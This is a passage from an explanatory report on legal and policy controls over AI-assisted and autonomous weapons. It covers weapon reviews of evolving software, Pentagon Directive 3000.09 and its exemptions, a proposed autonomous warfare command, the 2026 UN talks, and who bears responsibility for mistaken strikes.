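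The law doesn't specify how sure an officer must be. About 80 per cent of the flags that the officer with independent evidence accepted were launchers. Whether that is enough depends partly on what else the officer could have done. If a second officer was free and an independent check would have raised the share to 97 per cent, skipping it would be hard to defend. But "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so an officer may have to act on weaker evidence when a launcher is about to fire.

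An officer may also have only half a minute because a commander wants 1,000 targets attacked by the end of the day. The Protocol's wording covers both of them. The officer may have done everything feasible, while the commander, who could have chosen a slower pace, has not.

Software can estimate how many people are near a target, but the law has no formula for when civilian harm becomes excessive. A unit that puts a penalty for such harm into its weapon-matching software has therefore made part of that judgement before any strike is proposed. Someone still has to decide whether the software's result makes sense for each strike.

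The duty to call off an attack is hardest to meet after a drone loses its link. In the earlier case, the commander learned about the families in the wood at 10:01 but couldn't reach the drone. The decision before launch therefore matters more, because a commander who chooses "continue" knows that it may be impossible to cancel the attack later.

### Weapon reviews when the software keeps changing

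Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers the weapon's expected uses and does not replace the checks before each attack. The United States carries out legal reviews under its own rules, which also cover modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

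Legal review works well for a shell that stays the same for 20 years, but it is harder to apply to a detector that changes every two weeks. If each of the 26 updates a year needed a ten-day review, one product would take 260 days of review. A force could instead test each update on the same labelled images and send it to the lawyers only if false flags rise by more than, say, 20 per cent, or if the update lets the software attack a new type of target.

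Each new version should be compared with the last version the lawyers reviewed. If it is compared with the previous version instead, ten updates that each increase false flags by 10 per cent would raise the number from 100 to about 259 without triggering a review.

It's also unclear when software counts as a weapon. A platform that ranks targets has no warhead, but it may be part of a "means or method of warfare" because it affects what a force attacks and how. Article 36 leaves each state to conduct its own reviews, and states rarely publish them.

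Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum still requires a legal review of weapons, within the ten-day limit, but lets systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, avoid extensive review. He signed it on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, and the Pentagon later issued a corrected copy. Skipping extensive review is reasonable for a microphone that alerts a guard to the sound of propellers. But if a gun fires automatically at whatever a sensor's software labels hostile, a wrong label can kill someone. A legal review of the gun should therefore include the software that supplies its targets.

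### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it.

A *semi-autonomous* weapon is designed to attack only targets an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target.

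A weapon can be semi-autonomous if the operator selects one target or a "specific target group", such as the four tanks at a crossroads. A type of target does not count as a specific group, so a weapon ordered to hit any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

Both kinds of weapon must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. People can exercise judgement beforehand by setting limits on time and place. If the weapon can't complete an attack within those limits, it must stop or prompt an operator for more input. Forces must also test the weapon under realistic conditions, train its operators, and give them controls they can readily understand.

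In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That can be true only in a loose sense, such as a person activating the weapon, because the directive sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that choose their own targets.

American allies use similarly flexible language. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO calls for appropriate levels of "judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", the standard that philosophers have tried to define through tracking and tracing. Nobody can use these phrases to decide a particular case unless somebody specifies what the person must know and be able to do.

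### Senior review and its exemptions

The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and again before forces can use it. Its policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the head of research the first time and the head of acquisition the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

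The directive exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against urgent or mass attacks, provided they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

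The deputy defence secretary can also waive senior review for an urgent military need. An exempt weapon still has to pass the usual legal and safety checks.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, according to Lawfare, though many people, including some in the Pentagon, believe it bans certain weapons. Gubrud (2015) argued of the original 2012 version that its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons gave them "a green light", even if they were meant to kill people. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems.

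DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or about specific weapons in the review process. Without even a count of approvals and refusals, outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice.

### Whether the 2023 text still stands

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up military use of AI. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December no updated directive seems to be public.

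The 2023 directive appears to remain in force. Trump's memorandum cancelled an earlier presidential memorandum on AI but not the directive, which can run for up to ten years. The Pentagon could have issued a replacement without publishing it, although it published the 2023 version.

Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Gallego (2026) wrote that the 90-day deadline raised serious questions about whether officials had studied the risks enough. His letter asked about targeting recommendations as well as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

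### Three systems under the directive

The table applies the 2023 text to three systems like those in the earlier examples. The classifications are an interpretation of that text, not announced Pentagon decisions.

| System | Category | Senior review | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform recommends trucks to attack, and an officer approves each strike | Semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon system; otherwise outside the directive | No | Sending out orders with high scores automatically |
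| A drone follows a truck that its pilot has locked | Semi-autonomous | No | Letting it attack any similar truck if it loses the first |
| A swarm clears a wood of any launchers it finds | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before use | A waiver, or a use that fits an exemption |

The largest gap concerns the *recommending platform*. The directive covers only weapon systems, so if the Pentagon treats the platform as ordinary software, the rules on testing, training, auditable data and senior review don't apply. Those rules address many of the problems at Minab and in Iraq, where Central Command couldn't tell whether AI had contributed to a strike. Other Pentagon rules on software may still apply, but they need not require anyone to check whether the officer can exercise real judgement.

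The exemption seems reasonable for the *locked drone*. A pilot chose the truck, and testing can answer the main technical question, which is how reliably the drone stays with it. But if the drone loses the truck under a bridge and then attacks any vehicle of the same type, it is targeting a class of vehicles instead of an individual one. A drone designed to do that needs senior review.

The swarm clearly needs senior review if it hunts for launchers as a class. The answer is less clear if the commander sends it to destroy the launchers threatening other drones nearby, because an operator-supervised swarm that attacks only equipment might fit the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Unlike the exemption for crewed bases and ships, that one isn't limited to urgent or mass attacks. A broad reading would let much of an offensive operation count as defence of the drones taking part.

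The commander could also send the swarm against one particular formation of tanks. That would make it semi-autonomous, at least until the tanks scatter.

### The dispute over definitions

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive's definition should cover the command software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as drones and missiles. Its proposed definition covers any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as software that commands one.

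This would clearly cover a unit that lets orders with scores above 95 per cent go out without approval. The present text may cover that unit too, because it uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of "weapon system", which includes the equipment a weapon needs to operate. Under the directive, commanders also need approval to modify a system so that it no longer fits an exemption. Just Security favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them, and a sentence confirming that command software can be part of a weapon system would probably settle this case.

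Neither change would bring the platform that recommends targets under senior review, because an officer still intervenes before each attack. That keeps the platform out of the autonomous category even if the officer sees only a label, without independent evidence, and approves nearly everything. The directive could close this gap by requiring a separate review for software that proposes targets. Reviewers could plant known errors and measure how many of them officers catch under realistic time pressure.

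A broader definition would also have drawbacks. If it covered every program that can contribute to a strike, senior officials might have to review map displays and message converters, and would have less time for weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. CSIS doesn't want its definition to slow the military down. It argues for experimenting with autonomy now because Russia is already learning from its use in Ukraine.

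*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would set rules that emphasise human judgement and ultimate human responsibility, while also urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

### A new command for autonomous warfare

While an update to the directive is pending, the Pentagon is reorganising the people who will buy and use these weapons. In July it created an office to manage its uncrewed systems programmes (Williams (2026), *Under new management*). On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and set up a team called Project Agincourt to prepare the command within a year (Vincent (2026), *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon already has 11 combatant commands (The Straits Times, *Pentagon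 creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't exist yet. A memo dated 30 November, which became public on 2 December, calls for it to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Officials were to issue guidance to the forces by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, and choose a nominee for commander by 7 January. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that creating the command requires authorisation from Congress. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

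National Law Review disagrees, saying that the president can create a combatant command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the Senate must confirm its four-star commander. The budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants, similar to those of Special Operations Command, may require new legislation.

The Senate committee's bill proposes a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command as an alternative to Hegseth's plan. The command would have its own budget line and career fields and the authority to run operational tests, but less power to buy equipment than Hegseth's version. No other bill includes it, so it may be dropped in negotiations with the House.

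In either plan, the organisation that promotes autonomous weapons may also help to judge whether they are ready. Project Agincourt's leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand, and that nobody would declare a system "ready on paper", according to MeriTalk. Combat results are useful evidence, but testers should find out whether a swarm misidentifies civilians before it enters combat. The new command makes independent testing and the directive's senior review more important.

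The Vanguard USA reported that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had become the Super Intelligence Office, but this should count as unconfirmed because no official announcement or strong independent report seems to support it. In his memorandum of 28 September, Hegseth still assigned work to the "chief digital and artificial intelligence officer", though the name could have changed later.

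### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict or ban weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new protocol.

Before the convention's Review Conference of 16–20 November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on the elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding. The group's drafts from 2024 and 2025 described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. The agreed text may describe it differently.

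That wording would probably cover command software connected to a missile if the two together could attack without approval. It would not cover a decision-support system whose user approves each strike. A treaty based on it could therefore restrict the swarm in the wood but not the platform used at Minab. Existing humanitarian law still applies to attacks that use such a platform.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the conference to start formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, although its forces want more autonomous drones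 to overcome jamming.

Russia also raised procedural objections that led to some formal sessions being cancelled, diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom. The United States has long argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and has preferred voluntary measures.

China has supported a ban on a very narrowly defined class of weapons. In a 2022 paper for the talks, it proposed prohibiting lethal weapons that meet several criteria, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they kill indiscriminately. A swarm that its operator could recall would fall outside that definition. China's role in the November negotiations is unclear.

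The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It said the conference had missed an opportunity, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026.

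Votes in the UN General Assembly show much wider support, but they aren't binding. The Assembly passed resolutions on these weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. States negotiated the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions this way. Both treaties changed the practices of many armed forces, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could come faster and contain stronger rules, but it would leave out several countries developing the weapons.

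### Who is responsible when an attack goes wrong?

Suppose the officer approves the strike on the truck and it kills two farm workers who were carrying irrigation pipes. Under international law, the state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do, even when they use software, and it may owe compensation if the attack was unlawful. But a state can refuse to accept responsibility, and victims often have no court that can force it to.

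The operator may be criminally liable for intentionally attacking civilians, and some courts also punish recklessness. An honest and reasonable mistake is not normally a war crime. The commander can be liable for ordering a crime, or for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about. A program is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime, so the second rule is hard to apply when software caused the error, but the commander is still responsible for the decision to use the software.

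The supplier may be to blame if it hid a fault, but families would find it hard to win a lawsuit in the United States. American courts often protect a military contractor that followed government-approved specifications and warned of dangers it knew about. Nguyen and Horowitz, in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that Trump's memorandum places accountability for AI with the chain of command, not outside regulators.

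Some philosophers argue that this leaves a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of the argument in 2007. It seems unfair to blame programmers for a choice they couldn't predict, or a commander for an attack that the commander didn't choose, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. In the decision-support case, the officer had no reason to doubt the label, the developers had no part in the strike, and the commander relied on a system that had passed its tests. Perhaps none of them did anything bad enough to deserve punishment for the two deaths.

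Critics reply that people already die in war without anyone being guilty. The Navy disciplined nobody over the Vincennes, although its captain gave the order to fire himself. Critics also point out that people choose to buy the software, set its threshold and send it into a particular area, and can be negligent in any of those choices. A state can decide in advance who is responsible for each choice.

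The critics seem right that people remain responsible for these choices, but naming a responsible person in advance doesn't make it fair to blame them. If the rules make the officer answerable for every approval but the screen hides the footage of the farm, the officer becomes a scapegoat for somebody else's design. A fair system would also give the officer the evidence and time needed to refuse.

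The argument that nobody could foresee the error is weaker for commanders than for operators. In the launcher example, about ten of the 50 targets that the careful officer approves are not launchers, and the officer can't tell which ten. But a commander who has seen the test results and orders all 50 strikes knows that about ten will probably hit something else, and can be held to account for accepting that number of mistakes. This requires that someone measured the error rate beforehand and that there is a record that the commander saw it.
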